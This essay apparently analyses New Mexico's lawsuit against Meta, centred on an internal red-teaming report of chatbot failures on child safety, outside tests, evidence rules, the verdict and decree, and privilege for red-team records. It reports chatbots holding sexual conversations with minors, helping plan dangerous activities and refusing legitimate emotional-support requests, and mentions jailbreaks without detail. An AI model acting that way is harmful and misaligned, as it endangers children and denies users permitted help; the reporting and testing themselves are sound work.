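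The result looks bad for the product despite these uncertainties. Even allowing generously for grading errors, the testers found many ways to get responses that Meta's policies forbid, in the categories where a failure could most harm a child. If Meta's account is accurate, it decided not to launch the product, evidently because it also thought the result was bad.

### Outside tests of the released chatbots

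Journalists and campaigners have tested chatbots that Meta had released, so their results don't depend on the disputed question of whether the June product ever reached the public. These tests also show how the chatbots responded when a user claimed to be a teenager.

The best known of them produced the April 2025 findings about sexual role-play. For The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reporters set up accounts with various user ages, including some as minors, and had hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, according to Gizmodo. The chatbots could also hold sexual conversations in the voices of well-known actors, although the actors' contracts restricted this, according to Fortune (2025).

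Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology for children, published its own assessment of Meta AI on 28 August 2025. The assessment covered the assistant and its companion versions in Meta's standalone app and on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The group found that the safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis, and that the chatbots took part in planning dangerous activities instead of steering users away from them. It recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

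Some of its findings concern problems that a failure rate for single responses would not measure. The chatbots refused legitimate questions about friendship and emotional support, which a count of forbidden responses would leave out. Meta AI's memory also stored worrying details, such as extreme weight-loss goals, and brought them up in later conversations. A grader who saw one of those responses alone might find it fairly mild, but their effect on a teenager with an eating disorder could build up over weeks.

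Together, the two investigations covered many of the same subjects as the June report, including sexual conversations with minors, suicide and self-harm, and hate speech. One came out about six weeks before the report and the other about twelve weeks after it. So whatever Meta tested in June, publicly available chatbots were failing in similar ways at around the same time. This is the best available reason to doubt that the problems in the report were limited to a product that nobody outside Meta ever used.

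The outside tests can't show how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use either. The reporters and researchers were looking for failures, much as a red team does, and their published findings describe kinds of failure without giving a percentage comparable to Meta's. Common Sense Media was also campaigning against the product, and launched its findings alongside a petition to keep children away from Meta's AI companions. Its campaign is a reason to want the full assessment and test conversations rather than only the summary, though the Journal's independent results on sexual content make it less likely that the group exaggerated that part.

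Both investigations describe the chatbots as they were in 2025, and Meta kept changing them. It changed their behaviour after the Journal's story in April, yet Common Sense Media still found in August that Meta AI would engage with sexual content. Meta then introduced the new rules on self-harm. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in October that the limits it was placing on teenagers' Instagram accounts, modelled on the PG-13 film rating, would also apply to their conversations with AI. Children's advocacy groups were sceptical.

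Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reported that when Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, it let them keep using the general Meta AI assistant. The characters had caused most of the scandal, but Common Sense Media had judged the assistant unsafe for anyone under 18. It made that judgement before the new rules on self-harm and the PG-13 limits, so its results can't show how the assistant treated teenagers by the time McCoy testified. Meta used stated birthdates and age-prediction software to decide which accounts to block, so teenagers whom both methods mistook for adults could have kept talking to the characters.

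## What can a safety-test record prove in court?

Biedscheid let McCoy present the test results, but his reasons and any limits he placed on how the jury could use the results are not public. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rules of Evidence* give a company few grounds for keeping out its own safety tests. Deciding what such a test proves is harder, because the answer depends on the claim.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

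Under Rule 11-401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome. A safety test of a product in dispute would nearly always be relevant, but the claim determines which products are in dispute. Chatbots mattered in New Mexico's case, which was about what Meta had told families about its platforms, but not in the California cases that Axios described.

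Rule 11-104(B) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true, such as that Meta had released the product it tested. The party offering the evidence must produce enough proof to support a finding of that fact, but the judge may admit the evidence on condition that the proof comes later. Biedscheid therefore only had to think that a reasonable jury could believe McCoy was right to call the product "deployed", without deciding the question himself.

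Meta had a better objection under Rule 11-403. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Meta could argue that jurors would hear "66.8%" next to "child sexual exploitation" and assume that two thirds of children's conversations had gone wrong. That risk is real, but the word "substantially" makes the rule favour admitting evidence, and the judge has milder remedies than exclusion. If evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 11-105 requires the judge, on request, to tell jurors so. If fairness required it, Meta could also insist under Rule 11-106 that jurors see other parts of the report at the same time, such as a page on how the testers chose their prompts.

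Rule 11-107 bars New Mexico judges from commenting on the evidence to the jury, while the federal rules have no such ban. Judge Biedscheid therefore could not tell jurors how much weight he thought a red-teaming failure rate deserved. Meta's lawyers had to show the rate's limits through cross-examination or their own witness.

Biedscheid did let the jury consider at least one other artificial test. According to Daily Citizen's *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*, he denied Meta's pretrial motion to exclude the state's undercover investigation, which Meta called "ethically compromised". But the investigators used decoy accounts on the live platforms, so that ruling is weak evidence of how he would treat a test of an unreleased product.

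### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Under Rule 11-801(D)(2), an engineer's written report that a chatbot failed most of its tests is not hearsay when the state offers it against Meta. The rule covers statements that a party's employee or agent makes on a matter within the scope of that relationship, while the relationship lasts. The committee's commentary adds that such a statement need not have "admitted" anything or gone against the party's interest at the time, so it doesn't matter that the engineers were trying to make the product safer.

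If an outside vendor wrote the report, the state would have to show that the vendor was Meta's agent, that Meta had authorised it to report on the subject, or that Meta had adopted the findings. The state could also try the business-records exception in Rule 11-803(6), which requires that someone with knowledge made the record around the time of the tests and that the company regularly made and kept such records. Records from a well-run red-teaming programme would meet those conditions more easily than records of haphazard tests.

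The hearsay rules define a statement as an assertion by "a person", so a chatbot's reply or an AI grader's verdict does not seem to count as a statement. On that reading, Meta could challenge an AI grader's accuracy but could not object to its verdicts as hearsay. No known ruling in this case addresses the point.

### What the expert could add

New Mexico's Rule 11-702 allows a qualified expert to testify if specialised knowledge will help jurors understand the evidence. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges must also check that the expert's methods are reliable. New Mexico has not added that requirement to its rule, because its courts differ from the federal courts on whether *Daubert* applies to nonscientific testimony. Meta therefore had less room to argue that reading somebody else's test results was not a rigorous method. It could have objected that chatbots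 lay outside "social media integrity systems", the field in which Biedscheid had admitted McCoy as an expert, but the two subjects are fairly close.

Rule 11-703 lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. Experts may show that material to jurors only if its value in helping jurors judge the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. According to the commentary, this restriction prevents a party from using an expert as a "conduit" for evidence the jury should not have. The restriction would not have helped Meta much, since the report was probably admissible anyway as the company's own statement.

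Rule 11-705 was more useful to Meta. It allows an expert to state an opinion without first presenting the underlying data, but the other side can demand the data on cross-examination. Meta's lawyers could have asked McCoy about the prompts, the grading and how he knew that the product was public. If he couldn't answer, jurors could have given his opinions less weight.

### The rule on later repairs

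Suppose a chatbot harms a child in March and the company adds a filter in April. Under Rule 11-407, the child's family can't use the filter to prove that the company was negligent or otherwise culpable, that the product was defective, or that it needed a warning. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 407 Commentary* quotes the drafters of the similar federal rule, who wanted to encourage people to take "steps in furtherance of added safety", or at least not discourage them. A company might put off a repair if it expected a jury to treat it as an admission.

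The rule gives little protection to safety tests. It applies to measures "that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur", and a test does not make an injury less likely until somebody acts on the results. The federal drafters' examples were repairs, safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees. So if a company tests its chatbot after a child is harmed and then adds a filter, the rule covers the filter but probably not the record of what the testers found.

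The rule also covers only measures taken after an injury. If the company adds the filter in February and a child is harmed in March anyway, the rule does not cover the filter. According to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), a 1997 amendment to the federal rule made clear that it does not cover measures taken before the event that caused the harm. New Mexico's rule uses nearly the same words.

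A company that cancels a launch has the same difficulty, because nobody outside it has used the product and there is no earlier injury that cancelling could have prevented. Withholding a new product would not have made harm from Meta's existing chatbots less likely, so it would not help Meta to reply that people were already accusing those chatbots of harming children by June 2025. In any case, Meta wanted people to know that it had cancelled the launch, and had reason to exclude only the test results behind that decision.

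Meta's later changes, such as its stricter chatbot policies and its pause on teenagers' access to AI characters, fit the rule much better. Meta could have objected if the state had offered them to prove that the earlier chatbots were defective. The state could still have used them to contradict a witness or, if Meta denied that it could keep teenagers away from the characters, to show that it could. It is less certain that the rule covers a UPA claim at all. A misleading statement is not negligence or a product defect, although "culpable conduct" may be broad enough to include it.

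Companies sometimes want juries to hear about their improvements. In a federal case in California, a group of states asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep Meta's policy changes since the lawsuit out of the jury phase. She refused because the request was too broad, but let the states try again, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*. She also rejected five of Meta's own requests to restrict evidence because they were too broad, MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026) reported. Her rulings suggest that objecting to a particular record works better than trying to exclude a whole subject, though they don't bind a court in Santa Fe.

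### Fault, knowledge, deception and harm

A lawyer could offer a report like Meta's to prove several things, and it is much better evidence for some than for others.

A red-teaming record is good evidence that the tested version of a chatbot had a fault, because it records forbidden responses to actual prompts. To show a fault in a public product, the state would also need evidence that the product used the same model and safeguards. In finding that Instagram connected adults with children, the First Judicial District Court cited an older Meta test. The internal document, from June 2019, reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". That figure apparently described recommendations Instagram was really making, so the state did not have to connect the test to a public product.

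The June report is strongest as evidence of knowledge. It is dated, it came from Meta's files, and it shows that by 6 June 2025 people at the company knew this product often broke the rules. The exact percentage hardly matters for this purpose. The state could also offer the report only to show what information Meta had, not to prove its findings true, in which case it would not be hearsay.

The UPA requires a knowing misrepresentation but defines knowledge broadly. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Knowingly; definition* (2022), a model jury instruction, covers defendants who were actually aware that a statement was false or misleading and those who should have been aware "by using reasonable diligence". According to the commentary, the law also treats someone who intentionally remains ignorant as having knowledge. Meta would therefore have struggled to defend itself by arguing that the people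 who wrote its public statements never read the safety team's reports. A company that ran no tests could also be liable if reasonable diligence would have revealed the problem.

Justia's *2024 New Mexico Statutes* (2024) describes *Robey v. Parnell*, in which a contractor promised that an irrigation well would last at least fifty years, but it stopped working after three and a half. The customer proved that the contractor had made false or misleading statements, but lost the Unfair Practices Act claim because there was no evidence that he had made them knowingly. A record of an internal test that predicted the failure before he made the promise could have changed the result.

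The test in the instruction is what the defendant knew, or should have known, when it made the statement. A report from June 2025 therefore cannot by itself show that Meta knowingly misled anyone in 2023 or 2024. The state needed earlier evidence for those years, such as the safety staff's messages from the start of 2024.

To prove deception, the state needed something Meta had told the public or left out. The report was internal, so it could not have misled a parent. The state would have to compare it with a public statement about the chatbots, or one about safety broad enough to include them. The UPA also covers "failing to state a material fact" if the omission tends to deceive. Under *UJI 13-2501 NMRA* (2022), another of the New Mexico Supreme Court's model instructions, a fact can be material if the speaker has reason to know the listener is likely to consider it important.

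Parents deciding whether to allow Instagram would surely care that a chatbot on it often broke Meta's rules on child exploitation, but they would have much less reason to care about a product Meta never launched. In *Woodworker's Supply*, another case in Justia's notes, an insurer knew before an agreement took effect that its rates were too low, and did not tell the customer how it set increases. That evidence supported a UPA claim because the hidden information was about the policy the customer was buying. The June report would support a claim in the same way only if it revealed something about chatbots available to families.

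Huff's argument that Meta had disclosed the risks might not have rebutted such a claim. Parents warned only that some harmful content gets past the company's safeguards would not know that Meta's own chatbot might write it.

Civil penalties also require wilfulness. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Willful conduct* (2022) defines this as intentionally doing something "with knowledge that harm may result". Jurors consider wilfulness only after finding a violation. A failed safety test is good evidence that a company knew harm was possible. But the state must also identify what Meta then did despite that knowledge, such as making a reassuring statement or leaving a similar chatbot open to teenagers.

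A record of failures does little to prove that a safer design was possible. Better evidence would be a retest in which the repaired product failed less often on comparable prompts, or a rival product's better result on the same test. The employees who asked for a way to turn the chatbots off also evidently thought Meta could take that precaution. The state did not have to prove that a safer design existed to win a misrepresentation claim, but such evidence could help it argue that Meta had chosen to accept the risk.

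The report is weakest as proof of harm. Testers wrote the prompts, so even a perfect record of their results does not identify an injured child. The state would need chat logs, or testimony from families and the people who treated their children, to do that. A misrepresentation claim does not need such evidence, but the New Mexico Department of Justice also accused Meta of "unconscionable" conduct, which the statute defines as a practice that takes grossly unfair advantage of someone "to a person's detriment". Jurors also could not use a failure rate to count violations, because Judge Biedscheid instructed them to count young people in New Mexico, not chatbot responses.

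### The product that Meta held back

Meta's best argument from the report was that it had looked for a fault, found one and kept the product from the public. If that is true, the product cannot have hurt a child in New Mexico, and Meta had no reason to warn parents about it. Cancelling the launch is also evidence against wilfulness, since Meta acted to avoid the harm its testers had found. If Meta had told parents that it tested its products before release, the report would support that statement.

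Meta would have needed admissible proof of the cancellation. Rule 11-801(D)(2) covers only statements offered against the party that made them, so Meta could not use it to show the jury its own comment to Axios. Meta could have called an employee who took part in the decision to testify, or introduced a record of the decision that qualified as a business record.

Even with that proof, the argument is only a partial defense against a claim about chatbots already on the market. Suppose a carmaker cancels a new model because its seat belts fail in testing, but keeps selling an older model with the same belts. The carmaker deserves credit for cancelling the new model, but it now knows that the older one is dangerous. If the older model has different belts, the carmaker learns little about it from the test.

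In Meta's case, the language model and its safety filters are the equivalent of the seat belts. If the cancelled product shared them with the AI characters, Meta had reason from June 2025 to suspect that the characters would fail in similar ways. The state could ask whether Meta had run the same tests on the characters, and why it waited another seven months to pause teenagers' access. If the cancelled product used a different model, or if Meta had switched off the filters for the test, those questions would matter much less. The public evidence does not show which is true.

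The argument is also risky for Meta, because if the company considered these failure rates too high for a launch, the state could hold Meta's released chatbots to the same standard. But the state would need results from a released chatbot on similar prompts to make a direct comparison, and no such results are public.

The rules also limit how far either side could generalise from one product. Rule 11-404 bars a party from using someone's past acts to argue that they have a certain character and acted in keeping with it. If the rule applies to companies, the state could not argue that Meta was careless with every chatbot because it had been careless with one, and Meta could not use the cancelled launch to argue that it was generally careful. The state could still offer the same evidence to show what Meta knew.

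Rule 11-406 allows an organisation to prove a routine practice, but the examples must be "sufficient in number" to show that it was routine. If Meta had red-teamed every chatbot and withheld each one that failed badly, that would be evidence that it had taken the same care with the AI characters, but a single cancelled launch is not enough. The state could also cite the warnings, described by Reuters, that safety staff gave about the companions. Meta released those companions, so it could not rebut that evidence by citing a different product it had withheld.

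## What did the jury and the judge make of the chatbot evidence?

On 24 March 2026, after seven weeks of trial, the jury found that Meta had violated the Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

Under Instruction 16, which the First Judicial District Court quotes in its judgment, the jurors counted young people whose use of the platform depended on not knowing the alleged risks. A teenager who had fifty bad conversations with a chatbot would count once, as would one who never opened a chatbot but joined Instagram without knowing that adult strangers might contact her.

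The judgment doesn't explain how the jurors arrived at 75,000. They had heard from Zachary Ward that an average of 180,116 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024, and 75,000 is about 42% of that. They had also heard Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, estimate that 70,784 children in the state experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023. The jurors may have started from one of these numbers, neither of which is a count of chatbot users, or from something else.

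The verdict doesn't show whether the red-teaming report influenced the jury. McCoy presented the report on 16 February, and the trial transcript had passed 11,000 pages by 12 March. Most of the state's evidence was about the platforms, so the jury could easily have found against Meta even if it ignored the report.

The size of the penalty is also little help in judging how the chatbot evidence affected the jury. Jurors who chose the maximum evidently thought that Meta had behaved badly, and a document showing a 66.8% failure rate for "child sexual exploitation" may have contributed to that. Arturo Bejar's testimony may have contributed too. He said that if a user's interest is little girls, Meta's product "will be really good at connecting you with little girls". Because the jury reached the legal limit, nobody can tell whether it would have gone higher. Torrez wants to remove that limit,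 according to *New Mexico’s attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws* (Gioino, 2026).

### The judge relied on a different witness

On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's penalty, and imposed obligations lasting five years. Most of the fund, $420 million, is for treating young people's mental health problems, and another $90 million is for screening and assessment. The state had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid thought one that long would end up treating harms that did not yet exist. He reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility. He set aside no money specifically for harm from chatbots.

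Judge Biedscheid discussed chatbots in only one paragraph of his findings of fact, paragraph 33. He found that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He cited about eight pages of testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine testified on 7 May about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and about the dangers to users under 18. The jury never heard this testimony because Levine gave it in Phase 2.

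Neither paragraph 33 nor the rest of the judgment mentions the red-teaming report. Biedscheid did cite McCoy on addictive design, quoting testimony that people inside Meta considered autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications to be "dark patterns and addictive-like designs", and that Meta knew about the resulting harms. All of the McCoy testimony Biedscheid cited comes from 12 and 13 February, before the day McCoy presented the chatbot results.

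Biedscheid was willing to use Meta's internal tests. The paragraph just before the one on chatbots relies on a June 2019 test of what Instagram recommended to "groomers". He never explained why he used that test and not the newer chatbot report, but there are at least two plausible reasons. A nuisance claim depends on harm that is ongoing or highly probable, and the chatbot report was fourteen months old and covered a product that Meta said it never launched. He also drew on the proposed findings each side filed in June, and if the state's lawyers left the report out of theirs, he had little reason to look for it.

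The omission doesn't prove that Biedscheid gave the report no weight, since he wrote that he had considered all the relevant evidence from both phases. If the report helped persuade the jurors, it may also have affected his decision through their verdict. He treated the 75,000 violations as support for his conclusion that Meta had acted unreasonably, and wrote that the verdict "strongly established" the company's failure to give the public accurate and accessible information. But he also found that the state had proved unreasonable conduct in other ways, each sufficient without the verdict.

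### Misuse that Meta should have expected

Biedscheid returned to chatbots in paragraphs 157 to 159, where he explained what Meta had to do about them. He began by pointing out that Meta had presented evidence throughout both phases that adolescents frequently tried to get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet Meta "expressed exasperated surprise," he wrote, that people were not using its chatbots as instructed.

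He considered it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would use chatbots maliciously or mischievously, in ways that harm themselves or other people.

This has some bearing on Meta's complaint to Axios that red teaming does not reflect what users experience, although Biedscheid did not rule on that complaint or on the report. The complaint may mean that hostile prompts are rare in ordinary use. The judgment does not contradict that, because misuse can be "reasonably expected" even if few users attempt it.

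But the complaint can also mean that a company shouldn't be held responsible for what its chatbot does when people deliberately push it to misbehave. That position is much harder to defend after this judgment, at least in Biedscheid's court. If a developer should expect some teenagers to provoke its chatbot, then it has to plan for how the chatbot will respond, which is what these tests examine.

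How far this reasoning applies depends on the testers' prompts. A 14-year-old who dares a chatbot to flirt with her is the sort of mischievous user Biedscheid had in mind, but it would have been harder for him to call it "reasonably expected" that she would spend an afternoon assembling a jailbreak that took a professional tester several attempts to find. Without seeing the prompts, nobody outside the case can say how much of the 66.8% came from behaviour he would have expected of teenagers.

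Meta also had a possible answer to the contradiction, which is that lying about her age to get an account doesn't show that a teenager wants a sexual conversation with a chatbot. Biedscheid cited no testimony or exhibits in these three paragraphs, so it is hard to tell whether Meta made this argument or which of its witnesses had seemed surprised. But he didn't need to find that most teenagers would misuse chatbots, because evidence that many of them ignore Meta's rules was reason enough not to rely on instructions alone.

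### The two bans

In paragraph 159, Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" two kinds of interaction in New Mexico:

- users under 18 having romantic or sexualised interactions with Meta's AI chatbots
- adults using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

Neither ban would have surprised Meta's safety staff. The second covers the romantic characters under 18 that Ravi Sinha had objected to in January 2024. The first covers romance as well as sex and applies to all users under 18, so it is stricter than the limit on "explicit" conversations with younger teenagers that an employee attributed to Zuckerberg that February. Meta had already adopted much the same rule for teenagers in August 2025, after Horwitz's report. It could have reversed that policy at any time, but it would need a court's permission to be released from this order.

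Biedscheid's restriction on push notifications at night covers only accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to someone under 18. His chatbot ban has no such limit, which makes it more demanding. On a literal reading, Meta breaks the order if a chatbot flirts with a 15-year-old who registered as a 19-year-old, even if Meta's age-prediction software failed to detect that she was a minor. Biedscheid also required Meta to look for users who give away their real age in profiles, images, posts and comments, but that requirement doesn't cover what they tell a chatbot.

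He also set no acceptable failure rate. A chatbot that goes along with one forbidden request in 10,000 would do very well on most safety tests, but it would not have "prevented" the forbidden interaction. The order's text doesn't settle whether Meta must meet that strict standard. A court might well read it less strictly and ask whether Meta took effective precautions, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never break a rule.

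Some other boundaries are also unclear. A 16-year-old might ask a chatbot to read Romeo's lines while she rehearses Juliet's, which is romantic but presumably not what worried Biedscheid. An adult's conversation with a chatbot about being abused as a child literally "discusses" a sexualised interaction with a minor, and so does a parent's question about how grooming works. If Meta blocks such conversations to be safe, it will repeat a problem that Common Sense Media found in 2025, when Meta's chatbots refused legitimate requests for emotional support.

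The order may also have a large gap. Elsewhere in the judgment, Biedscheid wrote that his abatement orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, because WhatsApp does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reason makes sense for rules about recommendations, but it has no connection to chatbots, which Meta also offers on WhatsApp and which could hold the same conversation there. Paragraph 159 refers to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" without naming a platform, so the state could argue that it covers every platform, and Meta could point to the general exclusion of WhatsApp.

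Biedscheid was more willing to restrict chatbots than feeds. He refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, partly because such orders might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, and partly because they would put Meta at a disadvantage to its competitors. He raised neither concern about the chatbot bans, and he did not explain the difference. An obvious explanation is that Meta's own system writes the chatbot's replies, whereas a feed mostly shows other people's posts.

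### What the decree leaves out

Biedscheid did not order Meta to red-team its chatbots, measure how often they break the new rules or publish any test results. He could have required tests and measurements, because he did so for the detection and reporting of child sexual abuse. Meta must test changes to its system for reporting suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports. It must also tell the centre and the state at least once a year how much new abuse material it detects, and improve its detection rate by at least 5% over the five years. An equivalent rule for chatbots would have required Meta to measure their failure rate on a fixed set of prompts and then reduce it.

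The state had also asked for a Child Safety Monitor, an outsider who would check Meta's compliance, but Biedscheid refused. He called the state's account of what the monitor would examine, and by what standards, "extremely vague and, often, aspirational". He drew on Meta's comparison of itself to a polluting factory during the trial. A normal monitor would measure the pollution and report whether the levels were satisfactory, but the state's monitor would also have decided which pollutants to measure and how much of each was acceptable.

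He objected mainly to the lack of a standard. That is less of a problem for chatbots, because the order specifies which interactions Meta must prevent. A monitor could try to start a prohibited conversation from a test account and record what happened. Biedscheid allowed for something like this when he said he might appoint a monitor or special master (a person who handles a particular issue for the court) if one requirement kept causing disputes. He also let the New Mexico Department of Justice delegate its review of Meta's compliance to an agency or entity of its choice, including out-of-state experts. Torrez's investigators would know how to begin, because they used decoy accounts to build the original case.

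For now, the main check is Meta's own reporting. By 30 June and 31 December each year, the company must file a report in the public court record on its progress with every measure, including the chatbot bans. But Meta could comply by describing its policies and safeguards, without saying how often the safeguards failed in testing.

The state does not seem to have made chatbots a priority either after it won. In its August briefing to legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice listed ten reforms the court had ordered, from age verification to hidden "like" counts, but did not include the chatbot bans.

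### The position in December 2026

Meta said before Phase 2 that it planned to appeal the jury's verdict, according to Tech Policy Press' *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*. After the August judgment, a spokesperson told Gioino that the company disagreed with the ruling "and will appeal". It is unclear whether Meta has since filed that appeal or any court has paused the order.

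Biedscheid started the five-year period on 6 August but said it would pause during any appeal if Meta posted a supersedeas bond, a guarantee that it can pay if it loses. Meta's duties, including the chatbot bans, last only as long as that period, so a pause may suspend them too. If nothing has paused the period, Meta's first compliance report is due on 31 December 2026.

Meta could base an appeal mainly on larger issues than the chatbot evidence. Biedscheid acknowledged that he could find no New Mexico case in which a court had created an abatement fund, and no closely comparable binding decision on Section 230. Meta could also argue that the jury should never have seen the red-teaming report. But appeal courts generally overturn a verdict over wrongly admitted evidence only if the mistake may have changed the result. That would be difficult for Meta to show, because nothing in the verdict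 indicates what the jurors made of the report.

The $25 billion privacy ruling of October 2026 (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*) came from a separate lawsuit.

Meta's rules for teenagers have changed several times since the Journal's investigation, and Biedscheid credited the company with "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. The biggest change for chatbots came in January 2026, when Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters. It is uncertain whether that pause is still in place. Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic and sexualised interactions between teenagers and the characters, but did not order it to block teenagers' access. He also forbade Meta to weaken its "minimum standards of protection" without the state's agreement or a court order. That restriction may not cover the pause, because it appears in a part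 of the judgment about Teen Accounts, which are Instagram and Facebook's restricted accounts for under-18s. Meta could therefore have a good argument for letting teenagers use the characters again if it kept to the bans on romantic and sexualised interactions.

Torrez has meanwhile turned to other companies' chatbots. MLex's *AI chatbots under investigation in New Mexico, state AG says* reported that his office was examining how several platforms engage with young users. According to Gioino, Torrez was preparing in August to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he said children had become emotionally attached to. The company's name was not public.

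On 1 December 2026, Torrez filed an 83-page lawsuit over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The state alleges that Grok generated sexualised images of people in New Mexico, including children (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). This may not be the case that Torrez described in August, because it concerns images rather than emotional attachment. It is unclear whether he has filed the case he described.

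The Grok case will also depend partly on what a developer knew about its product's faults. The state alleges that the defendants received repeated warnings from "employees, testers and users" that Grok was prone to producing child sexual abuse material, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state did not say in its announcement when the warnings came. As in the Meta case, it is suing in Santa Fe under the Unfair Practices Act and asking for $5,000 for each wilful violation. Torrez will also want the testers' records if they worked for xAI and wrote down what they found.

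## Can a developer keep its safety tests out of court?

Once the state had Meta's test report, the company had few ways under the rules of evidence to keep it from the jury. A developer is better off if it can refuse to hand over such a report, which requires a privilege or a similar protection. Meta's reported objections to producing its chatbot records were about relevance and time, and no published account mentions a privilege claim over the June report. Such a claim would probably have failed, for reasons that apply to most red teaming.

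### Advice from lawyers

Rule 11-503 of the New Mexico Rules of Evidence lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain or provide legal services. The privilege also covers communications with people the lawyer hires to help give legal advice, which could include an outside red team.

Attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts. ALFA International's *New Mexico 2024 PLCT Compendium* (2024), a guide for lawyers, traces that rule in New Mexico to a 1966 decision, *State Highway Commission v. Steinkraus*. If an engineer emails a company lawyer that a chatbot failed two thirds of its tests on child exploitation, and asks whether the company has to warn parents, the state can't obtain the email. But it can demand the test results and ask the engineer under oath what the failure rate was.

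A company might try to protect the results too by having a lawyer order the tests. A federal court in New York rejected a similar argument from OpenAI in copyright litigation. According to Mondaq, the document in dispute was a spreadsheet in which OpenAI employees described and evaluated prompts to a ChatGPT model and the model's responses. OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had directed the work to help with copyright compliance. The ruling doesn't bind a court in Santa Fe, but the spreadsheet closely resembles a red-teaming record. In February 2026, however, a court let OpenAI withhold internal conversations about deleting pirated books, as Whitford (2026) reported in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*.

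IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* warns that privilege is harder to claim for tests of general performance that aren't tied to a particular legal question. It adds that routinely involving lawyers in red teaming may weaken the claim. A developer that marks everything "privileged" may also face a request for sanctions later. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reported in March 2026 that school districts and attorneys general planned to seek sanctions against Meta in the federal social media litigation in California. They complained that Meta had dropped its privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents and produced them months after fact discovery closed.

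### Work done because of a lawsuit

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Courts have applied it to AI tests, but those tests were part of the legal work.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), plaintiffs suing over the use of their books had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books and attached some of the results to their complaint. OpenAI wanted all the plaintiffs' prompts and outputs, including those that didn't help the plaintiffs' case. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the court protected the testing. Cox's *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (2026) describes a similar result in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in December 2025. The court treated the prompts and settings from an investigation as opinion work product, which gets the strongest protection, because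 they reflected lawyers' thinking about how to question an AI system.

A red team that tests a chatbot before release may write very similar prompts, but it does so to find out whether the product is safe to launch. Companies that suffer data breaches have fought over this difference for years. The best-known example is *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

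In 2015, the bank Capital One signed a contract with the security firm Mandiant. Under a statement of work from January 2019, Mandiant would investigate any security incident and write a report. The bank paid for this from a fund for "business critical" expenses. When it confirmed a breach that July, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which signed a new agreement with Mandiant and the bank four days later. Under that agreement, Mandiant would work at the law firm's direction and deliver its report to the firm. Customers sued and asked for the report.

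Judge Anthony Trenga had to decide whether litigation was the "driving force" behind the report. He asked whether lawsuits were a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without them. Nobody disputed that lawsuits were likely. But the bank had the burden of proof, and it couldn't show that the report would have been different:

- The old and new agreements described identical services.
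- Mandiant's pay came first from the existing retainer and then from the bank's cybersecurity budget, and the bank only later relabelled those payments as legal expenses.
- About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant received copies.

In June 2020, Trenga upheld an order requiring the bank to produce the report. He took the bank's sharing of the report as evidence that it had needed the report for its business all along. He didn't hold that the bank had lost its protection by sharing it.

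A red-team report that engineers use to decide on a launch would be even less likely to qualify for protection under this test. Before launch, the product hasn't hurt anyone, so a lawsuit is often just a possibility. Meta's position in June 2025 was unusual because New Mexico had been suing it for eighteen months and The Wall Street Journal had recently exposed its chatbots. Its lawyers could reasonably have expected claims about them. But Meta would also have had to show that it wouldn't have produced the report without the prospect of litigation, and it told Axios that it had decided against launching the product because of these tests. That comes close to conceding that the report had an ordinary business purpose.

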